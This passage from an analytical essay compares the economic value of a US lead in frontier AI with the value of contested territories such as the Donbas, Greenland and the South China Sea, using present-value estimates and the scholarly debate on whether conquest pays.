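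The US lead may have grown since the summer. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best US model scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model 47. The article estimated the gap could reach nine months. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lead, with a range of four to nine.

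A lead also gives a state time, which the formula leaves out. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that the United States can slow down for safety only by as much as it is ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, and US policy seemed to rest on the idea that a larger lead is always better. If so, a larger lead may never make the United States more cautious.

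### What rivals can copy

Rivals learn from whatever the leader publishes or sells. OpenAI's announcement of o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek matched within four months, included a graph showing that performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer. According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, even that graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

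Selling access to a model lets rivals train their own models on its answers, which researchers call distillation. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively using distillation to extract the abilities of advanced US models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it.

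The leader can partly control how fast AI spreads. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and developers now obscure their models' reasoning, which makes it harder to learn from. The US government has also tightened its rules on Asian data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites these measures as reasons a lead of three to six months might grow to nine.

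Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. On one test of computer tasks, GLM-5.2 scored about four points below a leading Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of the cost. Running these models at scale is harder than downloading them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for it uses at least 64 AI chips. A country with the weights but few chips can study the model but can't use it across its economy.

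### Who keeps the value

Inventors usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2 percent of the value of technological advances since 1948. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products.

That share gives a rough estimate of what the leading country might earn from selling AI. In the large scenario, AI adds $16 trillion a year to world output after ten years, and 2.2 percent of that is about $350 billion. Suppose US companies would get 90 percent of these profits if the United States led and 10 percent if it came second. The difference between leading and coming second would then rise to $280 billion a year, which is worth about $1.1 trillion today if it ends after ten years and $4.5 trillion if it never ends. Adding the $1.4 trillion from having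 AI seven months earlier brings the prize to between $2.5 trillion and $5.9 trillion, or 5 to 12 percent of what AI would add to the US economy.

AI companies may keep a larger share of the gain than past inventors did. Closed models earned 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, so customers will pay for the best model even when cheaper ones are available. That figure predates the strongest open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. They say AI models could become interchangeable goods with thin profits.

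Market share can also move quickly. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a RAND study which found that US models received 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025. Earlier that year, DeepSeek had raised China's share by ten percentage points in two months, to 13 percent, but the share then settled at around 6 percent. If customers can switch this easily, a 90 percent share of profits is a generous assumption for a leader only seven months ahead.

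Some of the profit goes to countries that aren't competing to build the best model, such as Taiwan, which makes chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan produces roughly 90 percent of some of the chemicals used in making chips. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths. These suppliers earn money from AI whichever country leads. CFR points out that a country that leads in models could still lose out if it can't get the inputs.

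Control of computing power could matter more than having the best model. If AI did much of the world's mental work, a country's supply of chips would limit how much of that work it could do, even if every country had equally good models. Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as China's binding constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a shortage of chips. A lead in chips is probably more durable than a lead in models, because a rival can copy a model more easily than it can build a chip factory.

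### The case that being first matters little

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed by Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, compared AI labs to makers of ever faster cars. A race driver cares whether a car can do 300 or 500 miles an hour, but for almost everyone else 100 is enough. He expects that a shrinking group of users will likewise need the very best AI model. Like Arbel and Tokson, he sees few network effects. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing when a friend uses Claude.

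He makes exceptions for cybersecurity, espionage and some advanced research, where second best may not be good enough. Being first also affects how much AI companies are worth, and so how many of their owners become rich. His comparison works well for tasks that current models already do adequately, such as summarizing a meeting, but less well for tasks that no model can do yet, because the first model good enough to run a factory without people would open a new market. But if a rival were seven months behind, the leader would have that market to itself for only seven months.

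A country can also build the best models and still be slow to use them. CFR cites a Microsoft study in which the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were near the top. This measure is crude because it treats someone who asks a chatbot for recipes the same as an engineer who uses one all day. Still, the ranking is evidence against the idea that the gains go mainly to the country with the best models.

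The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the image of an arms race comes partly from confusing companies with countries. AI companies compete for market share, so one company's gain is nearly another's loss, but countries can all become more productive at once. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. Electricity is another, and it took decades to measurably raise productivity. If AI takes even ten years, a head start of seven months is short compared with the differences in how quickly countries adopt it.

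The political scientist Jeffrey Ding provides the historical evidence for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that great powers rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, helped by its many mechanical engineers, who spread machine-based production across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, but it never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely.

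Ding's cases are good evidence that adoption can matter more than invention, but they are few, and the technologies in them spread through people who took years to train. An AI system able to install itself, redesign a firm's work and teach the staff could spread much faster. That would make each month of a lead more valuable, but it would also help the runner-up catch up.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) divides the contest into five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world market, to use AI in the military, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. Jackson borrows Ding's picture of a sprint followed by a marathon. The country that develops very capable AI first wins the sprint, but the benefits build up over the years in which people use it, as do the costs of accidents and misuse. A country that loses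 the sprint can still gain more overall if it handles those costs better.

Having AI seven months earlier was worth $1.4 trillion in the example above. An extra $68 billion a year in damage from AI accidents, only about 0.2 percent of US GDP, would cancel out that gain if leading caused it indefinitely. Jackson's argument depends on the leader having more accidents than the runner-up. That is plausible if the leader got ahead by being careless, but a leader that learned to manage AI sooner could equally have fewer.

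### When a lead grows instead of fading

The value of a lead depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Suppose two countries each produce $30 trillion a year and grow at the same rate, but one starts 12 months earlier.

| Growth per year | Leader's output compared with follower's | Gap after one year | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times | $0.9 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
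| 30% | 1.3 times | $9 trillion | $26 trillion |
| 100% | 2 times | $30 trillion | $480 trillion |

At 3 percent annual growth, a year's lead is worth about one good year of growth. At 100 percent, it makes the leader twice as rich as the follower. The ratio stays at two to one because both double every year, but the gap in dollars keeps growing. If that gap grows faster than the discount rate, its present value over all future years is infinite, so any finite estimate depends on the year in which the sum stops.

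The ratio widens only if leading makes a country grow faster than its rival. AI that speeds up AI research could have this effect, since the country with the better model would also improve its models faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, estimates how fast the gap in technology might then grow. At the recent pace, better software doubles the useful power of AI's computing about every six months, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. Suppose automated research makes this four times as fast, half of the progress in software affects the overall quality of a country's technology, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest:

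growth of the gap = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 a year

At a rate of 0.5 a year, the gap doubles in about 17 months. But the quarter and the half are assumptions Sytsma chose for simplicity. If the leader kept a tenth of the speed-up instead of a quarter, the rate would be about 0.2 and the gap would take more than three years to double. Sytsma treats 0.5 as the top of a range, and at the bottom of the range the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a year and halves in a little over two years.

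A lead can also grow without self-improving AI. In another of Sytsma's cases, the leader's technological advantage would fade on its own, but wide use of AI produces experience that makes the AI better, which leads to wider use. Profits from that use pay for more chips. If these effects are strong enough, the two economies keep diverging for 20 years. Sytsma finds that the follower can delay or prevent this divergence by acting early, while a lead based on self-improving AI is much harder to stop.

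Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with leads of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. In most of them, either the follower caught up or the leader became dominant. The simulations drew their inputs evenly from wide ranges, some of which were not based on data, so the share ending in dominance should not be read as a probability. The model also assumes that AGI can replace any worker, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it.

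*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* asks whether a leader could end up with more than 99 percent of world output. It assumes that growth keeps accelerating. In its simplest model, a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, so a larger country always grows faster than a smaller one. If one economy starts twice as large as another, its output in the model becomes infinite when the smaller one has only doubled. Real economies would run into limits first, but by then the gap could be huge.

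Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single larger economy, so if the United States kept its present quarter of world output, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A lead in AI might raise that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the paper estimates that a similar rise relative to other countries would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States would still depend on foreign suppliers, most obviously for chips. But even if cutting off trade temporarily reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output could still recover and pull away.

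Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to block profitable sales and accept a smaller economy in the short run. The paper concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep others from copying. According to the paper, the United States and its allies are the most likely to try, by extending their existing controls on chip exports.

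The prize formula counts a country's own output, which blocking sales reduces at first. A government that wanted its own citizens to be as rich as possible would usually sell. Blocking sales makes sense mainly for a government whose goal is instead a larger share of the world's output, even if the total is smaller.

Shulman claims that a power left out of an explosive expansion would be helpless against those taking part in it. This claim and his forecast of economies a thousand times as large as their rivals are reasons to take part in AI. They are reasons to be first only if the leader can stop the runner-up from growing, or if the leader's growth keeps accelerating. Otherwise, if economies doubled every year, a country that started a year after the leader would still be half the leader's size.

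### From economic lead to military dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. An economic lead isn't enough by itself. The Soviet Union deterred the United States for decades with a much smaller economy. The leader would have to turn its better AI into better weapons, build enough of them, and find a way past its rival's nuclear forces, all before the rival caught up. It would also have to be willing to use the weapons.

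If military technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, roughly what Aschenbrenner expects, the measured lead of seven months would amount to about six years of progress, far less than the 20 to 30 years in his Gulf War comparison. To gain 20 to 30 years in seven months, a state would need military progress at 34 to 51 times the normal pace, and its factories would have to keep up with the designs.

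A lead in AI could have military effects first in cyberattacks, because they need no factories. In July 2026 UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, then ranked third in the world in general ability. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took over the target, while the best models succeeded on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. These results support Furman's exception for security, where a model close to the best in general ability can still be much worse at breaking into computers. But Barry's gap of six to seven months suggests that rivals gain the same skills fairly soon, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

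In their 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers, and they think supporters of racing therefore overstate its benefits. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also rejects the idea that building AGI would automatically make a country dominant. It describes ways either the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI develops.

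None of this rules out a decisive advantage. If AI research accelerated sharply enough, even a seven-month lead could amount to decades of progress, and nobody has shown that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker with such technology. An estimate of the prize should therefore give this outcome its own probability rather than include it in a GDP estimate.

The rival's response also affects how much a decisive lead is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing to AGI would make nuclear war more likely. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent within months has a reason to sabotage the leading country's data centres, or even to attack, while it still can. That reason grows stronger as the leading country seems to get closer to a decisive lead.

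## Pricing a contested territory

One can price a territory in the same way as a lead in AI, by comparing the state's position with it and without it:

value of holding = present value of the income the holder can extract + strategic value − cost of taking the land − cost of rebuilding it − present value of garrisons, subsidies and sanctions

Each term involves choices, some of which change the answer tenfold. A territory's holder gains only what it can tax or seize beyond the cost of governing the residents, who consume most of what they produce. Many estimates start instead from the territory's total output. If a region produces $20 billion a year and its holder can keep 10 percent, that income is worth $40 billion at a discount rate of 5 percent. Counting all the output as a gain would give $400 billion.

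Pricing minerals takes more care, because their market price includes the cost of getting them out. Ore that sells for $100 and costs $80 to produce is worth $20 to its owner. The profit also arrives slowly, so a deposit that earns $1 billion a year for 50 years is worth about $18 billion today, although the profits add up to $50 billion. A region's output already includes its working mines, so adding the value of those mines to the value of the output counts them twice.

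Strategic value is harder to estimate because straits and hilltops have no market price. The most practical method is to estimate what the same security would cost without owning the land, for instance by renting a base, paying an ally or building more ships. If a state can get most of the security that way, the price of the territory should exclude most of the strategic value.

The costs to include depend on the decision. A government thinking of invading should count the cost of the whole war, but one deciding whether to give back land it already holds should count only the cost of staying, because it can't recover what it has spent.

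### Crimea and the Donbas

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and part of the Donbas, the coal and steel region formed by Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk provinces. It took more land after its full-scale invasion in 2022. That year the Canadian firm SecDev valued the mineral deposits under Russian control at $12.4 trillion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *WP* (2022). In February 2025 Ukraine's economy minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, put the value at about $350 billion (Tunik-Fryz, 2025, *Russia has seized US$350 billion worth of Ukrainian mineral resources*). Three months later the environment minister said the war had cost Ukraine's mining sector $1.7 trillion (Muravskyi, 2025, *Losses in Ukraine's mining sector reach US$1.7 trillion*).

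SecDev's figure is 35 times Svyrydenko's, a gap too wide for movements of the front line to explain. The larger figure makes sense only as the market price of everything in the ground. Forbes Ukraine valued the whole country's minerals at a similar total, $14.8 trillion, most of it coal and iron ore, according to The Moscow Times' *Rare Earths for Aid* (2025). The European Parliament's research service warns that maps of Ukraine's supposed mineral wealth rely on Soviet surveys that ignored the cost of developing the deposits (EP Think Tank (2025)).

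A rough calculation shows that $12.4 trillion far overstates what the deposits are worth to Russia. To sell that much in a century, Russia would have to sell $124 billion of minerals every year. That is more than three times the entire economic output of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk in 2013, the last year before the fighting, which was roughly $35 billion. Even if Russia could mine at that rate and kept a tenth of the revenue as profit, the deposits would be worth only about $250 billion today.

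The region's prewar output of $35 billion a year is a better starting point. If Russia could restore all of it and keep a quarter after paying for local services, a generous assumption, it would gain $8.75 billion a year, which has a present value of $175 billion.

The war destroyed much of the industry that produced that output. Kyiv Post reports that the Yenakiieve steelworks is running at 10 to 15 percent of normal capacity and the huge Stirol chemical plant is idle. The fighting destroyed the coke plant at Avdiivka, the salt producer in Bakhmut, the Azot chemical plant in Severodonetsk and the oil refinery at Lysychansk. New mines would be slow to replace them. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI points out that new mining projects in many parts of Ukraine can't begin until landmines are cleared.

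Russia almost certainly lost money on the conquest. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves in 2022, and if Russia never gets the money back, that loss alone exceeds the $175 billion value of the output. If the war also added $50 billion a year to military spending for four years, a cautious assumption, the total cost is $500 billion. Adding Svyrydenko's entire $350 billion to the value of the output raises the gain to $525 billion, but that barely covers the cost, which doesn't include rebuilding or any value for the soldiers killed.

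Crimea's naval base does little to change this, because Russia already had the use of Sevastopol under a lease that ran until 2042. Annexing Crimea removed the risk that a hostile Ukrainian government would end the lease, which may have mattered a great deal to Moscow.

### Greenland

After returning to office in 2025, Trump called on Denmark to sell Greenland and refused to rule out taking it by force, according to WVIA's *U.S. and Denmark reach deal to build U.S. military presence in Greenland* (2026). He hadn't named a price, so the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate one. Its *Pricing Greenland* (2025) values known deposits of 26 minerals and fuels at $4.4 trillion at market prices, with oil and rare earths making up two-thirds of the total.

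The think tank then estimated how much of this could be mined profitably. Greenland has 36.1 million tonnes of rare earths, but the US Geological Survey considers only 1.5 million tonnes, or 4.2 percent, worth mining. Applying the same percentage to every mineral cut the total to $186 billion. The think tank also tried to value Greenland's location by comparing it with Iceland. All the homes and commercial buildings in Iceland would cost $131 billion, or $1.28 million per square kilometre of the country, and at that price Greenland's area would be worth $2.76 trillion.

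Other estimates are much lower. Euronews (2026) cites one from the Economist, based on the island's private-sector output and the tax it could yield.

| Method | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All known minerals and fuels at market price | $4.4 trillion | American Action Forum |
| Iceland's property value per square kilometre | $2.76 trillion | American Action Forum |
| Minerals worth extracting, at market price | $186 billion | American Action Forum |
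| Past US land purchases, scaled up for economic growth | $12.5 to $77 billion | David Barker, in American Action Forum |
| Private-sector output and possible tax revenue | $50 billion | The Economist, in Euronews |
| US offer of 1946, as the same share of US GDP | $12.9 billion | American Action Forum |
| US offer of 1946, adjusted for inflation | $1.6 billion | American Action Forum |

The Iceland method gives such a large number because it scales by area, which values Greenland's empty ice as if it had as many houses per square kilometre as Iceland. Scaling the $131 billion by population instead, with about 390,000 people in Iceland and 56,000 in Greenland, values Greenland's location at about $19 billion.

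Past purchases aren't much help either. ArcticToday's *Can the US put a price tag on Greenland?* points out that France chose to sell Louisiana and Russia chose to sell Alaska. Denmark, however, has refused to sell Greenland. NBC News's price of $700 billion circulated widely, but the investment analysts Golubovich and Orlov complain that media reports usually don't justify such figures.

Even the $186 billion overstates the gain, because it is still a market price. If mining companies could extract those minerals evenly over 50 years and keep 30 percent of the revenue as profit, they would earn $1.1 billion a year, worth about $20 billion today. Denmark supports Greenland with around $768.5 million a year (Thorsson, 2025, *What is Greenland worth?*). Continuing that support forever would cost a new owner the equivalent of $15 billion today, leaving a gain of $5 billion. If the mines took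 ten years to open, the profits would be worth only about $12.5 billion today, and the owner would lose money.

Ten years may be optimistic. Straight Arrow News' *Greenland holds vast mineral wealth* reports that the island has two active mines and few roads. In January 2026, S&P Global found only a handful of mining companies still committed to Greenland. One exploration company had given up its licence for a zinc and lead deposit the month before. American ownership wouldn't make the ore easier to reach, though a US government might allow oil drilling, for which Greenland has stopped issuing licences.

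Trump's stated reason for wanting Greenland was security, and the deal that ended the dispute shows that a state can get much of that without owning the land. He signed an agreement with Denmark and Greenland in September 2026, and the Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to none in November. The United States can build new facilities at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig and expand its existing Pituffik Space Base. The agreement has no expiry date, gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments, and bars countries outside NATO from building military facilities unless all three governments consent (Percival, 2026, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*). It would still apply if Greenland became independent (KSL's *Denmark approves security deal with US and Greenland, seeking to ease tensions*). Greenland remains Danish, although Trump has said the United States now "owns" it (Hindustan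 Times' *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*).

Much of this wasn't new, since a 1951 treaty already let the United States deploy forces in Greenland, where it had several bases during the Cold War. When Trump announced the deal, it was unclear how it would differ from that treaty, according to the Associated Press article *Denmark’s leaders are cautiously optimistic about Trump’s announcement of a Greenland deal*. If access already provided most of the security, sovereignty over Greenland was worth far less than the island's strategic importance suggests.

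### The South China Sea

China claims almost the whole South China Sea, and five other governments have competing claims. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates the sea's proved and probable reserves at 3.6 billion barrels of oil and other liquids and 40.3 trillion cubic feet of natural gas. At the prices used for Greenland, about $80 a barrel and $2.19 per thousand cubic feet, the reserves are worth $378 billion before any costs. An older EIA estimate, since replaced, was three times as high for oil and almost five times as high for gas.

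Most of the oil and gas fields discovered in the South China Sea lie close to shore in uncontested waters, according to EIA's *South China Sea Energy Profile*. The Paracel Islands, which China, Taiwan and Vietnam all claim, have no reserves and little geological promise. The Spratly Islands have less than three square miles of habitable land, scattered across 158,000 square miles of sea. The US Geological Survey estimates that the area around them may hold between 0.9 and 3 billion barrels of undiscovered oil, with an average estimate of 2.1 billion, and about 8 trillion cubic feet of gas.

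At the same prices, the average estimate for the Spratlys comes to $187 billion. But nobody has found this oil yet, and the EIA doesn't count it as commercial because nobody knows whether extracting it would be profitable. If production began in ten years, lasted 30 years and left a profit of 30 percent, the oil would be worth about $18 billion today, less than one-thousandth of China's yearly economic output.

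The estimate is larger if China could enforce its claim everywhere and take all its neighbours' proved and probable reserves. It would gain 2.2 billion barrels of oil and 34.6 trillion cubic feet of gas, worth about $250 billion before costs, or about $480 billion if the gas sold for four times the US price, as it can in Asia. The dispute also makes these resources less valuable to everyone. The Philippines successfully tested a gas well at Reed Bank in 1976, but Chinese protests stopped the work, and a later Philippine project there has stalled. The Spanish company Repsol cancelled a project off Vietnam in 2017 after China objected.

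People who argue that the South China Sea is a great prize usually cite trade instead. About 18 million barrels of crude oil a day passed through the sea and the Gulf of Thailand in 2023, 43 percent of all crude moved by ship, according to EIA (2024). China's trade in goods through the South China Sea was worth $1.47 trillion in 2016, almost 40 percent of its total.

These figures measure the value of cargo that a state wouldn't own even if it owned every reef in the sea. It also couldn't lawfully charge ships for passing. For China, the benefit of control is protection against someone else closing the route. If a closure forced ships to take a longer route, at a cost of 2 percent of the cargo's value, a year's closure would cost $29 billion on $1.47 trillion of trade. If holding the islands cut the annual chance of such a closure by one percentage point, it would save China an average of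 $290 million a year, which is worth about $6 billion today.

A full blockade would do far more damage than a detour, so this estimate could be much too low. But a navy strong enough to blockade China could stop ships outside the South China Sea or close to Chinese ports, whoever owned the Spratlys. The three air bases China has built there would matter more in a regional war than for peacetime trade, and their military value depends largely on how likely that war is.

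### Does conquest pay?

Scholars have argued for more than a century about whether a state can get rich by conquering another. In *The Great Illusion*, the journalist Norman Angell (1909) argued that it can't, because modern wealth rests on credit and contracts. If a conqueror seizes property, it destroys the trust that made the property valuable, and the damage spreads to the conqueror's own banks. If it leaves property alone, the wealth stays with its owners. When Germany annexed Alsace, he wrote, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. He compared annexation to London taking over the county of Hertford, which would make no Londoner richer.

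Angell also used bond prices as evidence. Belgian government bonds paying 3 percent sold at 96, while German ones sold at 82, so Belgium borrowed at about 3.1 percent and Germany at about 3.7 percent. Norway also borrowed more cheaply than Russia. Angell argued that if military power made countries rich and secure, the great powers should have had better credit than small ones.

The bond prices are good evidence that a small state could prosper without an empire, but they don't measure what a conquered province yields. The example of Alsace is also incomplete, because even if individual Germans gained nothing, the German state could tax Alsatians and draft them into its army. The economist J. H. Jones was more cautious in *The Economics of War and Conquest* (1915). He accepted that a war of conquest could bring some economic gain, but argued that the expected gain was worth considerably less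 than the war would cost.

Later writers who thought conquest didn't pay relied more on nationalism, expecting an occupied people to strike, sabotage and resist until the occupation cost more than it brought in. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman tested this against twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies: Germany's in both world wars, the French-led occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can suppress resistance and force people to collaborate, and that richer societies offer more to take. He attributed poor returns, such as Germany's in Belgium during the First World War, to a lack of ruthlessness.

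Liberman also argued that modern technology helps the police more than it helps a resistance movement. Others had suggested that resistance movements benefit from the computers, photocopiers and free press a modern economy needs, but he answered that databases, cameras and microphones help the police even more. And because few people in a modern economy grow their own food, an occupier can tell them to work or starve.

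In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), Stephen Brooks found two weaknesses in this evidence. One is that Liberman looked only at countries that an invader had managed to conquer and exploit. A population that fights hard enough to keep an invader out would probably also be hard to exploit, so these cases overstate how easy occupation is. Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from France, but it might have extracted much less from Britain.

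Soviet rule in Eastern Europe was Liberman's only case after 1945, and his weakest. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with Eastern Europe accounting for 64 percent of that cost, or almost 2 percent of national product. In 1988, a report that put subsidies to the East European allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Moscow took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but it got little from the other countries it occupied.

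Brooks then argued that spreading production across countries reduces what an invader gains, even if it meets no resistance. He expanded the argument into a book in 2005. In the past, an invader that captured a car industry got nearly everything it needed to make cars. Now the engine may come from one country, the transmission from another and the body panels from a third. An invader that captures the transmission factory has to build or buy the other parts, while the foreign firms that used to buy the transmissions look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the factory.

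Economies based on knowledge are even harder to loot. Skilled people can leave, and an occupier can't tell whether an engineer is working as easily as it can with a miner. Investors also stop funding new ideas when a conqueror might confiscate the results. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its troops searched the banks' computers and found that the money had already been moved out of the country electronically.

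Much of this is deduction, because Brooks had good data on how production had changed but no case of anyone conquering an economy that had changed this way. His data included a rise in foreign direct investment from about $60 billion in 1985 to $315 billion in 1995. He limited his conclusion to the most advanced countries. That conclusion applies well to Taiwan, whose chip factories need foreign machines and chemicals. It applies poorly to a region of coal mines and steelworks such as the Donbas, where Liberman's argument is stronger.

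The three disagree less than they seem to, because they count different things. Angell asked whether conquest makes ordinary citizens richer, while Liberman asked what an occupying state can extract. Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the war and of sanctions by other countries, and he accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay once those are included. In Ukraine, for example, Russia might one day run the Donbas at a profit, but the profit would have to be enormous to repay what Russia spent and lost in taking the region.

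### Why states fight over land worth little

If conquest is rarely profitable, most territorial wars must have other causes. The largest collection of evidence is the Issue Correlates of War project, which Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay describe in *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*. They identified 843 cases in which one government officially claimed land that another held, and recorded six things that might make the land valuable. The tangible ones are natural resources, a strategic location and a resident population. The intangible ones are whether a state considers the land part of its homeland, whether it has an ethnic, religious or similar tie to the land, and whether it governed the land within the past 200 years.

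| Feature of the claimed land | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Permanent population | 86% |
| Challenger considers it homeland | 77% |
| Current holder considers it homeland | 67% |
| Strategic location | 62% |
| Natural resources | just under 50% |
| Challenger once governed it | about 40% |
| Ethnic, religious or similar tie | about 35% |

More than half of the territorial claims involved land with no known valuable resources. New claims have also become less about material gain since the Second World War. A smaller share of them involved resources or strategic locations, even though better technology was finding minerals and oil in places once thought worthless.

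In *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, the political scientists Paul Hensel and Sara Mitchell studied 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe. They found that claims to land with high intangible value were significantly more likely to lead to military confrontations and wars. They didn't expect their second finding, that states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over such land. A likely reason is that governments act on the claims they care about, by force or by negotiation, and leave the others alone for decades. The second finding counts against the common view that nobody can compromise over sacred or ancestral land.

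Most territorial claims never lead to deaths. In every period that Frederick and colleagues examined, between a third and just under half of claims led to a military threat or the use of force, and fewer led to deaths. A third of the claims that began between 1900 and 1945 turned deadly, compared with six of the 45 that began after the Cold War. The data end in 2001, so part of that drop may be because the newest claims had had little time to turn violent.

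These data record whether a feature is present, but not how much a government would give up for it or what its leaders hoped to gain for themselves. A leader can benefit from a war that costs the country money. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, when the islands had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and the junta faced protests at home. Victory might have kept them in power, but they lost, which soon ended their rule. Leaders can also seek personal gain from territory without a war. Marc Jacobsen, of the Royal Danish Defence College, told the Associated Press that the Greenland deal let Trump show he was a good businessman.

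A state may also fight for land of little value to protect its claims to more valuable land elsewhere. Suppose a country has ten border disputes, one over land worth $1 billion and nine over land worth $10 billion each. If giving way in the small dispute raises the chance of losing each of the others by five percentage points, the country can expect to lose another $4.5 billion on average. It could then rationally spend up to $5.5 billion to keep $1 billion of land. This reasoning depends on rivals concluding that a country that gives way once is more likely to do so again, and governments may overestimate how closely others are watching.

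Land can also determine who would win the next war. A state that gives up a mountain pass or a naval base may be unable to refuse its rival's next demand, so it resists the first one much harder than the land alone would justify. This explains why a government values such land highly, but not why the two sides fail to reach a settlement that avoids war, which is a question for bargaining theory.

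What a state spends on territory can put a number on these motives only if the state knew the cost in advance. If Russia spent $500 billion on land that would earn it $175 billion, the other $325 billion might be what identity, security and Vladimir Putin's own position were worth to it. But in February 2022 the Kremlin expected a short war, so the $325 billion may reflect how badly Russia miscalculated more than how much it wanted the Donbas.

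## Comparing the two in the same units

A province can bring in income for centuries, while a lead in AI may be gone within a few years. Present value puts both on the same footing. For a gain that stays level for some years and then stops, the formula is:

present value = yearly gain × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years) ÷ discount rate

A country that produces $30 trillion a year would have a slightly smaller economy than the United States, whose 2026 output the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast at $31.8 trillion, according to Коваленко, in *World’s largest economies in 2026*. If leading in AI adds 1 percent to that country's output for five years, the lead brings in $300 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the five years of income are worth 4.58 times the yearly amount, or about $1.4 trillion. If leading adds only 0.1 percent for two years, the income is $30 billion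 a year and is worth 1.91 times that, or about $57 billion. Income that never ends is worth about 33 times its yearly amount at the same rate, so a territory that provides it needs only about a seventh of the yearly income of a five-year lead to be worth as much.

The territorial values so far were calculated with a discount rate of 5 percent, and the choice of rate matters more for land than for a short lead. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the US government paid 4.82 percent on ten-year bonds in late November 2026. But part of that makes up for inflation, which was 3.8 percent over the year to October, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. For sums in today's dollars, the safe rate could be as low as 1 percent, or somewhat higher if investors expect inflation to fall. Neither a lead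 in AI nor a conquered province is as safe as a US bond, so 3 to 5 percent is a sensible range.

### The comparison

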